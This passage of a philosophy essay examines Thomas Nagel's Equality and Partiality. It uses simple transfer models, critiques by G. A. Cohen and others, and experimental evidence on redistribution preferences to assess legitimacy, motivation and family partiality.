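| 40 | 60 and 60 | The richer person |

Now let the incomes be 60 and 40. Suppose the poorer person can reasonably reject only transfers below 5, and the richer person only transfers above 10. Any transfer from 5 to 10 is acceptable to both. In general, if *L* is the smallest transfer that the poorer person could not reasonably reject, and *U* is the largest that the richer person could not reasonably reject, an acceptable transfer exists only if *L* ≤ *U*. In the more unequal society, *L* is six times as high and *U* only twice as high. Nagel fears that something like this happens as inequality grows, so that the claims of the poor come to exceed the sacrifices that the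 rich have to accept. The model cannot show that this pattern is real, because it assumes it.

A compromise transfer of 25 misses each person's limit by 5, and any other transfer misses one of the limits by more. If we measure unacceptability by the distance from a person's limit, Nagel's rule for choosing from the impersonal standpoint selects 25. But an arrangement is legitimate only if no one can reasonably object to it, and at 25 both people still can.

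Scanlon's essay suggests a way out of the deadlock. He thought it unreasonable to reject a principle because it burdens you if every alternative would burden someone else much more. If people always had to compare burdens in this way, the person with the weaker complaint would have to give way, and some arrangement would nearly always be acceptable to everyone. But Nagel allows people to reject a demand as excessive even when someone worse off would lose more without it, and the deadlock depends on this permission.

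The model leaves out production, although a high tax may change how much people earn and so how much there is to share. It also reduces people's lives to their incomes. Daniel Cohen thinks Nagel's book has a similar fault, because it concentrates on resources that a government can give or withhold and neglects goods such as self-esteem and self-understanding, which depend on social relations. A wife whose husband controls a comfortable household income may have a complaint that no transfer between households would resolve.

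The two people in the model disagree only about money. Nagel's 1987 essay concerns people who also disagree about what is good in life and what kind of equal consideration they owe one another. Two citizens with identical incomes might each reasonably object to living under the other's religious law.

The most important omission is the starting point from which sacrifice is measured. A transfer of 20 looks like a large sacrifice for someone who starts with 100. But if Rawls is right about property, that income depends on the rules the two people have to judge. If we start from equal shares of 60 instead, a richer person who ends up with 80 has gained 20. Whether a demand is excessive may depend on which starting point is right.

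### Utilitarianism, equality and a guaranteed minimum

Nagel considers several political ideals and thinks each fails because someone could reasonably reject it. Utilitarians, for example, would want both people to have 60 if they get the same welfare from the same income and each extra unit adds less than the one before, because total welfare is then highest. That takes a transfer of 40, twice the richer person's limit. Nagel objects that utilitarians give too little independent weight to each person's special concern for their own life, and so may demand sacrifices that the well-off could reasonably refuse.

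Utilitarianism can also be unacceptable to the poor. Suppose the poorer person has an illness, so that a given percentage rise in income does them only a third as much good as it would do the richer person. If welfare rises with the logarithm of income, total welfare after a transfer *t* is ln(100 − *t*) + ⅓ ln(20 + *t*), which is highest when *t* is 10. The ill person would get less than a healthy person in the same position, and could reasonably reject that.

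Strong equality avoids this second problem, because an egalitarian does not give money to whoever turns it into welfare most efficiently. Nagel is drawn to equality from the impersonal standpoint, which gives priority to the worse off at every level. But a system has to be acceptable to people who occupy both standpoints. In *Problems of Convergence*, Nagel says we must move from egalitarian impartiality to "the mixed point of view of real members of a society". From there, the richer person sees the loss of 40 as a change to the only life they have, and Nagel thinks they could reasonably refuse it.

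A guaranteed minimum would demand less. Its defenders think impartiality requires only that everyone has certain basic goods: rights and liberties, security, self-respect and enough to meet basic material needs. Above that level, people may keep whatever they get from the economy. With a minimum of 35, the transfer would be 15 and the richer person would have no complaint. Nagel says the "fatal mistake" is to assume that the poorer person would have no complaint either.

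His reason is that the poorer person has a personal standpoint too. The defender of the minimum uses the richer person's attachment to their own life to justify stopping at 15, then expects the poorer person to accept 35 while someone else enjoys 85 under the same laws. If partiality allows the richer person to refuse to give more, it should also allow the poorer person to reject this arrangement. As Daniel Cohen explains, Nagel objects to systems that neglect the reasonable demands of the worst-off to give the better-off benefits they have no reasonable claim to, rather than to all inequality.

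A defender of the minimum can answer that the poor have no strong complaint once they have a decent life. In *Mind the gap*, G. A. Cohen notes that readers to the right of Nagel will wonder why he is so certain that a high minimum with large inequalities is inadequate. Cohen is an egalitarian, but in his Gifford Lecture *Political Philosophy and Personal Behavior* he denies that a state shows disrespect or callousness merely by guaranteeing a high minimum and leaving the rest to the market. Nagel can accept this, because a respectful government may still run an unfair system. Nagel's case against the minimum therefore rests on his belief that the worse off have priority even when nobody is badly off. Someone who thinks people's claims stop being urgent once they have a decent life has little reason to share that belief.

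### Why Nagel accepts a high minimum

Nagel then recommends something close to the option he has just rejected. As a practical aim, he favors a high social minimum with fair equality of opportunity. He thinks this comes closest to legitimacy among the arrangements people might realistically support, since the better off may be just impartial enough to accept it.

Nagel also thinks that perhaps nobody can seriously pursue anything more equal until people take a high minimum for granted as part of the natural order. "Then it will be time to complain that it is not yet good enough," he writes.

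In the model, a transfer of 15 is still illegitimate, but it cuts the poorer person's shortfall from 30 to 15 without giving the richer person any ground for objecting. The poorer person can vote for it as an improvement and keep campaigning for more. This advice makes sense only if it matters how close a system comes to legitimacy, and not just whether it is legitimate. Nagel's definition of legitimacy has no degrees, so his advice needs a further judgment about which reasonable objections are worse to leave unanswered. He evidently thinks it is worse to leave people in poverty than to leave inequality above a decent minimum.

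### Rich and poor countries

The last chapter of *Equality and Partiality* is about the world as a whole, where Nagel thinks the gap between what the poor may demand and what the rich may refuse is widest. Any arrangement that leaves the rich roughly as they are gives very little weight to the lives of the world's poorest people, but one that fully met the claims of the poorest might drastically change the lives of the rich.

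Nussbaum (2005), in *Mutual Advantage and Global Inequality*, quotes United Nations figures that put the ratio between incomes in the richest and poorest countries at about 3 to 1 in 1820, 35 to 1 in 1950 and 72 to 1 in 1992. These figures compare the two extremes, so they exaggerate the difference between a typical rich country and a typical poor one, but they show how much further apart two countries can be than the two people in the model.

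The number of people also matters. Suppose one person has an income of 72 and ten others have 1 each. Giving each of the ten another 5 units would cost the richer person 50, more than two thirds of their income. They would have 22 left, and each of the others would have only 6. If we compare claims one person at a time, as Nagel does, each of the ten has a stronger claim to the next 5 units than the richer person has to keep them. But the richer person bears the whole cost, and may reasonably object at some point that the total is too much.

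In *The Problem of Global Justice*, Nagel (2005) explains why he came to limit the demands of socioeconomic justice to people who share a state. Citizens must obey their state's laws, and the state claims to make those laws in their name, so they can demand a justification for the inequalities that result. No world government rules everyone in this way, so people in other countries can demand only humanitarian help, meaning relief from extreme suffering and protection of their basic rights.

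According to Miklosi, this view also rests on a premise he calls the responsibility thesis, which holds that inequalities can be unjust only if some agents are responsible for them. Nagel thinks no collective body is responsible for the global distribution of income in the way that citizens are jointly responsible for the results of their own institutions.

The change in Nagel's position makes agreement across borders easier by reducing what the poor may demand. If the two people in the model live in separate states, the poorer one is no better off than before but can now object only to being left in severe need, not to the inequality itself. If relieving that need takes a transfer of 10, *L* falls from 30 to 10, and any transfer from 10 to 20 is acceptable to both.

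Many philosophers find this hard to accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Justice* observes that citizenship seems as morally arbitrary as race or gender, and cites the political theorist Joseph Carens, who compares it to a feudal birthright. In a passage that the libertarian *Mises Review* quotes, Nagel himself calls birth in a poor country "as arbitrary a determinant of one's fate" as birth in a poor family. But he thinks an arbitrary inequality is unjust only if a shared authority imposes it on people while claiming to act for them.

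Borders make this answer harder to defend. Pomona College's course notes *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2018) point out that workers from poor countries could give their children a higher standard of living if rich countries let them in. The notes add that few people are outraged about borders, because people tend to accept what they do not know how to remove. This acceptance does not satisfy Nagel's test, which is whether people could reasonably reject an arrangement. Rich states use force to keep these workers out. Nagel can reply that a state does not claim to act in the name of the people it excludes, but it is odd for a government to owe people less because it does not claim to represent them.

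Nagel does not expect global inequality to remain outside the scope of justice forever. He argues that states usually gained power before their citizens made them more legitimate. Global justice may have to develop in the same way, beginning with effective international institutions that are not yet legitimate but give people someone to hold accountable. If he is right, people may have to live under an arrangement that many could reasonably reject before there can be one that everyone could accept.

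### Whether the rich may refuse

The deadlock depends on the richer person's right to refuse a transfer above 20. In his 1992 review of Nagel's book, G. A. Cohen asks whether the rich may reasonably refuse large sacrifices. Cohen's Gifford lecture takes up a related argument from Nagel's earlier reply to the libertarian Robert Nozick. Nozick had said that people who want to help the poor can give to private charity. Nagel answered that it can be right to tax people for this purpose even though it would be unreasonable to insist that they give the same amount voluntarily. One reason was that voluntary giving makes "excessive demands on the will".

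In his lecture, Cohen distinguishes the cost of an action from its difficulty. Threading a needle is difficult but costs almost nothing, while writing a large check is easy but expensive. He imagines a soldier who can save a comrade only by losing a foot. Cutting off the foot with a knife would be terribly hard, but pressing a button that starts an electric blade five minutes later would be much less hard, although the soldier loses the foot either way. Cohen thinks that giving money is like pressing the button, because a standing bank order makes it routine. Most of the sacrifice is the loss of the money, which is the same when the state takes it.

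Nagel's other reason, which Cohen takes more seriously, was that people who give alone may fall behind others like them. If Johnny's father buys him a new bicycle, Molly's father will find it hard to explain that he has given away the money for hers. A tax on both families also removes this problem. Cohen was discussing voluntary gifts, but his distinctions also limit the objections that the richer person in the model can make to a compulsory transfer. The transfer requires no difficult act of will and does not put them behind others with the same income, so their objection has to be about the money itself.

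Cohen accepts that everyone is entitled to a private life that social duty does not invade, but he says the real issue is its size and shape. In an equal society, people could still choose their own religion, food and games, and their private spaces would be more similar in size. This is a serious challenge to Nagel. If each person's own point of view has special importance for that person, the poorer person has as good a claim to room for a life as the richer one, and it does not follow that someone who already has more room may keep it.

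The rich cannot settle whether an arrangement is acceptable by announcing how much they are willing to pay. Crooked Timber's *Cohen on Justice and Equality reading group (1)* (2009) discusses Cohen's argument about incentives, which begins with the British tax cut of 1988. Cohen argues that what the advantaged are willing to do is their own choice and the poor need not treat it as a fixed fact, so a richer person's refusal to pay 30 does not show that 30 is too much.

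Edmundson (2013), in *Ought We to Do What We Ought to be Made to Do?*, doubts that the state can have a duty to make people do something they would have no duty to do on their own. In his example, Pooh is stuck in the only exit from a cave, and the children behind him can escape only by blowing him up. Some people would say that the children may do it but that Pooh has no duty to help. Edmundson replies that any reason strong enough to require the children to sacrifice Pooh must also require Pooh to submit. Similarly, if the poorer person's need is strong enough to require the state to take 30 in tax, the richer person cannot reasonably refuse to give it. Nagel therefore has to hold that the personal standpoint limits the poorer person's claim itself, rather than just excusing the richer person for resisting a valid claim.

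Nagel has two replies to Cohen. The first is that people build their lives around the resources they expect to have. They take on homes, work and obligations to others, and losing these may be worse than never having had them. Cohen accepts that people used to wealth may feel deprived on an income that others find sufficient, but he adds that this counts only if we measure equality at least partly by welfare. If we measure it by resources alone, expensive habits don't entitle anyone to more. Nagel's reply is also strongest during a change from one system to another, since people who grow up expecting 70 will not have built their lives around 100.

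Nagel's more basic reply is that someone who must always give way to a greater need has no personal standpoint that counts against others' claims. Sypnowich (2022) gives this some support in *The Demands of Equality*, arguing that a concern for living well involves taking the demands of equality seriously but also having some respite from them. But respite might mean freedom from constant calculation, which a fixed tax can provide at almost any rate. Nagel has good grounds for limiting what the rich must give, but neither reply shows that the limit must be lower than what the poor may demand.

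### Whether "reasonable" assumes the answer

A common objection to contractualism is that it is circular. We ask whether an arrangement is fair by asking whether anyone could reasonably reject it, but we seem to need to know what is fair before we can tell whether a rejection is reasonable. The problem is easy to see in the model, because once we have set the limits at 30 and 20, we need only arithmetic to work out whether an arrangement is acceptable.

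Nagel's wording is open to this objection. In a sentence that Daniel Cohen quotes, Nagel says that a legitimate system reconciles impartiality with "reasonable partiality", so he uses the word "reasonable" to explain what people may reasonably reject. Cohen compares this to the reasonable person of English and American law, whose beliefs are in practice whatever twelve jurors decide on the day. Nagel was aware of the general difficulty long before 1991. He began *The Justification of Equality* by conceding that it is hard to argue for the intrinsic value of equality "without begging the question".

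Nagel cannot count every refusal, since somebody will refuse any arrangement. In a discussion of the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, David Estlund distinguishes mere disagreement from objections that deserve a veto, and he excludes crazy or vicious objections from the second group. Nagel also cannot define a reasonable refusal as one that serves a person's interests, because that would turn the test back into a bargain. He needs some moral standard for deciding which objections count.

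Nagel's standard excludes some arguments. Many people's small gains cannot outweigh one person's disaster, because an objection has to come from some individual's point of view. The strong cannot object that they would do better by using force. Someone who defends absolute property rights, as Nozick does, must also show what those rights do to the lives of the people under them. We can know all this without first deciding how much the rich should pay, so the test is not empty. We can also describe much of the relevant evidence, such as how ill a patient is or how a tax would change a household's life, before we judge whether any objection is reasonable.

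This reply answers the general charge of circularity better than it defends the deadlock. People can agree about which kinds of objection count and still disagree about how strong an objection has to be. Someone who puts the richer person's limit at 40 can accept Nagel's test and conclude that strong equality is legitimate. Someone who thinks the poorer person has no reasonable complaint above 35 can also accept the test and conclude that the guaranteed minimum is legitimate. Nagel rejects both conclusions because he finds both complaints reasonable, but he has no independent measure to persuade someone who finds only one of them reasonable.

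## Whether partial people would support impartial institutions

Nagel's second doubt about the moral division of labor is that people may not support impartial institutions, because they are themselves partial. Even if the town finds a health tax that no household or patient could reasonably reject, people still have to vote for it, pay it honestly and keep it at the next election.

### How private aims enter politics

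The division of labor itself creates the difficulty. Daniel Cohen points out that institutions are not "free-standing entities". They last only while people support them, and those people are the same parents, employees and business owners whom the division of labor leaves free to look after their own affairs.

Partial people bring their private aims into politics. A parent still cares about a daughter's prospects when voting. Nagel thinks democratic politics makes this problem worse by encouraging citizens to treat the political process, and the public institutions it controls, as mere means of advancing private interests. Institutions that should express everyone's impartial concern then serve whichever private interests win politically.

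If every household in the town votes for the policy that leaves it better off, at most 100 of the 1,000 vote for the $120 tax and the rest vote against it. The service closes, although nobody wishes the patients harm. Alternatively, the majority could keep the service but move its money from the patients' illness to checkups for healthy households, in which case the service would still collect its tax but no longer serve the purpose that justified it.

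The parent would also lose some private freedom, because voting to close the service to pay for more piano lessons removes the main justification for spending so freely on lessons at all.

Self-interest does not always have this effect. Suppose nobody knows who will fall ill, and each household has a one in ten chance of needing the $1,200 medicine. The tax then buys insurance worth $120 on average, and a household that dislikes risk will vote for it. But this support lasts only as long as the uncertainty. If a test shows that 900 households will never need the medicine, those households lose their selfish reason to pay. People usually learn early in life whether they come from a rich family or have an unusual talent, so the desire for insurance gives adults little reason to reduce inequalities of class and talent.

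Nagel looks for a change in what citizens of a democratic market society think they are responsible for, and does not expect abolishing capitalism to solve the problem. He generally considers capitalist society better than the alternatives, even though it produces "large and inheritable inequalities" that he finds intolerable from the impersonal standpoint. He observes that altruism has been just as scarce in socialist societies, and that attempts to make up the shortage by force have failed.

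### Reaching the arrangement, keeping it and living by it

Impartial institutions are motivationally feasible only if people could be moved to set them up. The voters who would have to introduce them grew up under different institutions and made their plans around those. A household may favor equality in principle but be able to afford its mortgage only at the present tax rate.

The people with the most to lose may also have the most influence over policy. *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking* (Preuss, Reyes and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who found that whether the United States adopts a policy is strongly related to its support among business groups and the richest tenth of the population, and unrelated to the preferences of the average American. Preuss and colleagues add that the evidence from other countries is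 mixed.

Whether people would adopt an arrangement is a separate question from whether it would be stable, that is, whether it would produce the support it needs to last. Frightened voters might set up a health service during an epidemic and lose interest in it ten years later. People might also become devoted to a service they grew up with, even if they would never have voted to introduce it. Nagel relies on this second possibility when he hopes that people will come to take a high social minimum for granted before they aim at anything more equal. A poll showing that today's voters reject a tax is evidence about whether a society could adopt it now, but much weaker evidence about whether their grandchildren would keep it.

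Even a stable arrangement might require people to hold conflicting attitudes. A market economy relies on people who want to earn more, but in an egalitarian state those same people must be willing to vote to give up much of what they earn. In later work on Rawls, Nagel asked whether a society can be truly just if its institutions are egalitarian but its members act as individualists within them.

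An engineer can bargain with her employer for a raise of $10,000 and then vote for a tax that takes 60% of it without contradicting herself. She wants the $4,000 she will keep, and she thinks other people have a better claim to the $6,000. Similarly, a lawyer can fight for one side in court and still want the judge to be fair.

The strain on her is psychological. At work she has to care about winning, try to beat applicants who may need the job more than she does, and persuade her employer that she is worth the money. On election day she has to see the same money as something she happened to receive under the current economic rules, and that someone else would have received under different ones. Years of successful bargaining make it harder for her to see the money that way.

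G. A. Cohen holds that justice governs personal choices as well as institutions, and he thinks the problem is not only psychological. According to the Gifford Archives' summary of his Gifford lectures, he opposes the view that people may be as self-seeking as they like within the rules, provided those rules do more for the worst off than any others would.

Cohen's concern is clearer if the engineer can choose how much to work. Suppose that at a tax of 60% she earns an extra $10,000, which yields $6,000 in revenue, but at 70% she cuts her hours and earns only an extra $8,000, which yields $5,600. A voter who wants to help the poor should then choose 60%. But the 70% tax would have raised $7,000 if she hadn't cut her hours. She can vote sincerely for the best tax available, even though her own choice to work less is the reason a better one isn't available.

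Nagel's arrangement can accommodate some of this, since it permits people to have private aims, and only the most demanding egalitarian would expect the engineer to work the same hours at any tax rate. But it fails if she votes with the same attitudes she needs at work. So Nagel has to explain why someone with ordinary ambitions would vote against her own financial interest.

### Responsibility for class and talent

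Nagel's answer is that citizens should accept society's negative responsibility for the inequalities it merely allows. This doctrine sets a standard for justifying institutions, but he also needs it to change how people feel about paying for them. People who believe that the market distributes income by itself, and that the state then interferes, will see a tax as money taken from them to help the unlucky. If they instead believe that citizens jointly maintain the market's rules, they will see both their own high incomes and other people's low ones as partly the result of those rules, and may come to think of the tax as correcting an arrangement for which they share responsibility. Daniel Cohen calls popular acceptance of the doctrine the key to Nagel's egalitarianism because it would lead the better off to see their good fortune in this way.

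The change Nagel wants becomes more demanding as it extends to more kinds of inequality. Most people agree that an employer should not turn away a qualified applicant because of race or sex. Many also accept that society should help a child whose parents cannot afford books or a good school, since children do not choose the class they are born into. Nagel, like Rawls, applies the same reasoning to natural talent. Two people may have had the same schooling and work equally hard, yet one earns five times as much because of a rare gift for mathematics. She did nothing to deserve that gift, and Nagel holds that a legitimate system must deal with such inequalities too.

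Nagel expects people to resist the idea that they have no right to the rewards of their abilities unless others also benefit. People regard their abilities as part of who they are, in a way that their parents' money is not, so the idea can seem like an attack on their independence. Talent is also hard to separate from what people do with it. A mathematician did not earn her gift, but she may have spent fifteen years developing it, and a tax on what she earns from it may feel like a tax on that work.

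The remedy also differs, because a government can forbid discrimination and pay for schools to let people compete on more equal terms. But talent produces inequality through fair competition, as employers bid against each other for scarce abilities. To reduce that inequality, the government has to change what the winners receive. Someone who has always thought of justice as fair competition may feel that this takes away what the winners fairly won.

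Nagel can reply that nobody is proposing to take away the mathematician's talent or tell her where to work. He can add that citizens who together sustain an economy that pays people according to their genes have to justify doing so. One possible justification, which Rawls accepts, is that higher pay leads talented people to do work that benefits the worst off.

This reply makes a good case that society is responsible for the mathematician's salary, but it does not establish that the salary is unfair. A voter could agree that she would have earned less under different laws and still think she deserves what she earns under the present ones. The responsibility thesis that Miklosi finds in Nagel's later work has the same limitation, because it makes responsibility necessary but not sufficient for injustice. To support Nagel's institutions, citizens also have to believe that unequal talent is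 a poor reason for unequal pay, and many who accept that society is responsible for salaries may reject this.

### Self-interest in choices about taxes

Economists have run experiments on how people divide money when they are impartial and when they are not. The experiments help distinguish two obstacles to support for institutions like those Nagel describes. People may know what is fair and vote for their own interests anyway, or they may disagree about what is fair. The economists were not setting out to test Nagel, though, and their experiments cannot show how people would behave after a lifetime under such institutions.

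A model that Harrs and Sterba (2025), in *Fairness and Support for Redistribution*, set out makes the difference precise. The government taxes all incomes at a rate *τ* and divides the proceeds equally. A voter with income *y*, in a society where the average income is *ȳ*, wants money but also dislikes any departure from the tax rate *m* that they consider fair. If *γ* measures how much they care about fairness, they choose *τ* to maximize

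(1 − *τ*)*y* + *τȳ* − *γ*(*τ* − *m*)²/2.

The best rate for this voter is *m* + (*ȳ* − *y*)/*γ*, or the nearest possible rate if this falls below 0 or above 1. It equals the rate they consider fair, raised if they earn less than average and lowered if they earn more. The adjustment is smaller the more they care about fairness.

Suppose the average income is 1, and two voters with incomes of 1.5 and 0.5 agree that a fair tax is 40%. If *γ* is 5, the richer voter wants 30% and the poorer one 50%, so they are close enough to compromise. If *γ* is 1, the richer voter wants no tax and the poorer one wants 90%, even though they still agree that 40% is fair. This illustrates an important part of Nagel's doubt, which is that people who reach the same impartial judgment may still fight over taxes like rival interest groups.

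The most direct evidence on this obstacle comes from *Preferences for Redistribution and Perception of Fairness* (Durante, Putterman and van der Weele, 2013). The laboratory experiment involved 336 Brown University undergraduates in groups of 21. Each group had provisional payoffs from $0.11 to $100, in the same proportions as pre-tax incomes in the United States. Students chose a tax rate from 0% to 100%, with the proceeds split equally among everyone. They chose a separate rate for each of four ways of assigning the payoffs: by chance, by the average income of the area they came from, by a general knowledge quiz and by a game of Tetris.

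Students first chose a tax as outside observers, knowing that it would apply to the other twenty people but not to their own payoff. On average they chose 49% when chance determined the payoffs, 38% when Tetris did and 37% when the quiz did. In most sessions, observers had to pay to raise the tax. They gave up an average of $2.25, just over a tenth of what they expected to receive, and reduced inequality among the others by 41%.

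They then chose taxes that would affect them too, before they knew their place in the distribution. Finally, in seven of the sixteen sessions, 147 students learned their rank and could revise their choices. Those in the top ten places chose an average tax of 20.7%, and those below them chose 83.1%. Whether people had earned their payoffs or received them by luck no longer systematically affected the students' choices, although it had mattered when the same students were observers.

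Fairness still had some influence. Students who had chosen high taxes as observers also tended to choose higher taxes after learning their rank, though the effect was small. Of the students whose own earnings would have been highest with no tax, 31.5% still chose one. But self-interest was by far the strongest motive once students knew their rank, and Durante and colleagues report that other experiments on redistribution have consistently found it to be important.

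The results also show how self-interest can produce equality. In a distribution like that of the United States, a few very high incomes pull the average up, so most people earn less than the average. In the last stage of the experiment, 318 of the 588 choices, or 54%, came from students who would gain most from a 100% tax. If everyone had voted selfishly, complete equality would have won. In the town, where only a tenth of the households need the medicine, selfish voters would abolish the health service. Whether selfish voting produces equality therefore depends on how many people gain from it, but Nagel wants institutions that people would support for a better reason than self-interest.

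The experiment also comes close to testing whether one person can be both a competitor and an egalitarian. Students competed at the quiz and at Tetris, learned how they had done and then set a tax on the winnings. Most who did well chose low taxes. But they competed for only a few minutes, and the tax applied to only one afternoon. The researchers warn that the order of the stages may have affected the results, since some students may have felt free to be selfish after being generous, and others may have tried to look consistent. Nobody voted, and no student heard anyone else's reasons for their choice, though public argument is one of the main ways citizens might change their minds.

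### Disagreement among impartial people

Removing self-interest would not be enough if people disagree about what is fair. To study such disagreement, economists use spectators, people who divide money between two others and gain nothing themselves. Durante and colleagues compare the outside observer's role to that of Adam Smith's impartial observer, and the description would fit Nagel's impersonal standpoint quite well. But a spectator has nothing at stake, whereas Nagel's citizen has to see the situation impartially while remaining one of the people in it.

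Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden compared spectators from the general populations of the United States and Norway. *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) describes the design. Two workers did a task online, and one then received $6 and the other nothing. In some pairs a lottery picked the winner, and in others the more productive worker won. A spectator could leave the result alone, divide the money equally or choose something in between.

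The researchers measured each division by a Gini coefficient, which in this case is 0 if the workers receive equal amounts and 1 if one of them gets everything. Americans accepted an average of about 0.36 when luck decided the winner and 0.56 when performance did, which leaves the winner with about $4.08 and $4.68 respectively. Norwegians accepted less inequality in both cases, but they too accepted more, by about 0.15, when the winner had performed better.

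Preuss and colleagues repeated the experiment with 271 MBA students at Cornell University, many of whom will probably become managers. These students accepted a Gini coefficient of 0.43 when luck decided the winner and 0.62 when performance did. When redistribution had a cost, so that the loser gained only 50 cents for every dollar taken from the winner, the coefficient they accepted after a lottery rose by 0.20. Such a cost has had little or no effect in samples of the general public.

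The difference from the general public is modest, about 20 cents of the winner's $6, but the students had no money of their own at stake, so it cannot come from a wish to protect it. If future managers have more political influence than other people, their sincere views about fairness could hold back redistribution even if they always voted impartially. Nagel is worried about people who fail to act on their impartial judgments, but many of these students acted on theirs and chose more inequality than he would like.

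The largest study of this kind, *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025), covers more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. It found that whether people accept an inequality depends much more on its source than on the cost of reducing it. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *A global geography of justice*, the average Gini coefficient participants accepted was 0.366 when luck decided the winner and 0.678 when performance did. When redistribution wasted half of what the winner gave up, the figure for luck rose only to 0.417.

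The newspaper also reports how people divided among three views of fairness. About half were meritocrats, who accept inequality that comes from performance but not from luck. About 30% were egalitarians, who reject both kinds, and just under 20% were libertarians, who accept both. AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit*, a press release on the study's publication in September 2026, says that people in China and India were especially ready to accept inequality due to luck, and that the meritocratic view was strongest in richer, more equal, more individualistic and democratic countries.

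Most spectators in these experiments let the better performer keep more, which seems to count against Nagel, but the results do not show what people think about talent itself. A worker may complete more tasks in five minutes because they think faster or because they try harder, and a spectator who sees only who won cannot tell which. Someone might reward effort but object to rewarding talent. To test Nagel's view, researchers would have to show spectators pairs of workers who tried equally hard but differed in ability.

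Support for redistribution also varies with what people believe causes inequality. Harrs and Sterba classified 1,975 Americans by how they divided money as spectators and asked them about real policies, such as universal health care. Egalitarians supported redistribution more than libertarians did by 0.88 standard deviations, while the gap in support between the lowest and highest income brackets was 0.46. Meritocrats who believed that luck causes most inequality were as supportive as egalitarians, but those who believed that merit causes it were at least as opposed as libertarians. Harrs and Sterba found a similar pattern among 10,366 people in five European countries.

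This gives Nagel's remedy some support. Meritocrats made up about half of the American sample, and they might favor more redistribution if they came to see class and talent as forms of luck. Almås and colleagues found that people around the world already believe luck creates more inequality than merit does. But in their 2022 review they also report evidence of a self-serving bias in such beliefs. A successful engineer has a motive to believe she earned her success, so her private interest may influence her opinion of what is fair before it influences her vote.

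Harrs and Sterba's comparison of fairness and income also needs care. Egalitarians and libertarians together made up only about 17% of the American sample, so the larger gap is between two small groups with opposite views. The study also measured stated support, and people answering a survey about health care know that their answer will not change their tax bill. Students in the laboratory gave great weight to their own income when the tax would really apply to them. Voters are somewhere in between, since a tax may cost them a lot but one vote almost never decides an election. That may make it easier for them to vote for what they think is fair than to give the same money away.

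### Rawls on stability

Rawls expects just institutions to generate much of their own support. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he describes how people who grow up under them would acquire a sense of justice in three stages, at each stage responding in kind to what others do for them. Children first come to love parents who plainly love them. As they take part in schools, jobs and other associations, they come to trust people who visibly do their share. Finally, they become attached to the principles behind their society's institutions, as they realize that these institutions have benefited them and those they care about.

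In the town, a girl who received care from the health service would grow up among neighbors who pay for it without complaint. As an adult she would feel guilty about cheating on her taxes, and would vote to keep the service even if she expected never to need it again. On Rawls's account, partiality helps explain this, because her sense of justice begins with her parents' love for her and grows through gratitude for what others have done for people she loves. The same love can lead parents to seek unfair advantages for their children.

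Nagel (1991), in *Egalitarianism*, questions whether people could be moved to live by an egalitarian position based on Rawls's theory. Reciprocity gives the better off a good reason to support some system of social cooperation, since their incomes depend on other people's cooperation. It gives them a weaker reason to support one system over another. An engineer, for example, might be grateful for her schooling, pay her taxes honestly and still vote for a decent minimum instead of strong equality, because she would do better under the minimum and poorer people would still be reasonably secure. Rawls would say that a sense of justice leads her to ask which system is fair, and not just which one benefits her, but Nagel doubts the strength of that motive.

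Some evidence suggests that institutions shape people as Rawls expects. Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden report tentative evidence that experience with democracy makes people more universalist, so that their altruism depends less on how closely related they are to the person they could help. *Universalism* (2025), the published version of the study, found among 64,000 people in 60 countries that universalism is associated with many left-wing political views, though the pattern varies greatly between cultures. If democracy widens people's concern, and wider concern leads them to favor redistribution, democratic institutions could build support for more equal ones. But both links are uncertain, and Nagel would point out that democracy also teaches people to use politics for private ends.

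The comparison between Norway and the United States is harder to interpret. Norway has a generous welfare state, and Norwegians accept less inequality than Americans do even when they face the same choice. Decades under the welfare state may have made Norwegians more egalitarian, or they may have built it because they were already egalitarian. A survey taken at one time cannot be used to determine which explanation is true, and both may be.

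Some welfare states have not prevented inequality from growing. *Value in equality* (2025), a policy brief from the International Panel on Social Progress, reports that the richest 1% in France held 17% of the country's wealth in 1980 and 27% in 2023. This suggests that a society can keep an extensive welfare state for decades without producing enough support for policies that would stop wealth from concentrating. It does little to refute Rawls, who never claimed that such societies were fully just or that every institution would win support.

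Rawls also does not need every citizen to be strongly impartial. Fehr and Wu (2026), in *An agenda for real world fairness*, point out that concern for fairness can change overall outcomes even if only some people have it. In the town, the 100 households that need the medicine would have a majority if 401 of the other 900, about 45%, joined them. In Durante's experiment, 31.5% of the students chose a tax against their own interest. If only that proportion of the 900 joined, the service would get 384 votes out of 1,000 and close. But the tax is just 0.2% of a household's income of $60,000, so the additional voters needed would not have to care very strongly about fairness to support it.

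Partial people are therefore much more likely to support a cheap health service than an economy that removes the rewards of talent. A modest tax takes little from those who lose by it, they may support it because they want insurance, and that support may become a habit once people have grown up with the tax. Strong equality would take far more from the most successful people, and most voters would have to accept that better performance does not always deserve better pay. Norway is the most encouraging case for Rawls in these experiments, but its citizens still let the better worker keep more, and Almås and colleagues found nearly the same share of meritocrats there as in the United States.

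## How favouring one's family rebuilds inequality

Inequality would return even if the town's citizens overcame every difficulty of motivation, voted for impartial institutions, paid their taxes honestly and never asked an official for a favor. The division of labor would still leave parents free to favor their own children. In *Options*, Nagel accepts that people need not be egalitarians at home, but warns that what they do there also affects public life and creates inequalities that a just society has to take seriously.

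A parent who pays the $120 health tax and spends the rest of the $1,200 on a daughter's piano lessons has done everything the arrangement requires. So have richer neighbors who pay for their son's lessons, tutor and private school, and later for the deposit on his house. Both households act out of love, but the son has better prospects than the daughter, even if the two are equally able and work equally hard. He will probably earn more, and so be able to do more for his own children.

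This undermines part of the institutions' purpose, because Nagel's practical recommendation combines a high social minimum with fair equality of opportunity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity* explains that equality of opportunity rules out caste, in which birth fixes a person's place, but allows hierarchy. Rawls's "fair" version requires that children with similar talent and motivation have similar prospects, whatever their class background.

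Rawls saw that family life stands in the way of equal opportunity. *Legitimate Parental Partiality* (Brighouse and Swift, 2009) quotes the passage in which he asks "Is the family to be abolished then?" and admits that equal opportunity, taken by itself, "inclines in this direction". He thinks the problem is less urgent once a society follows his other principles, which allow economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst off.

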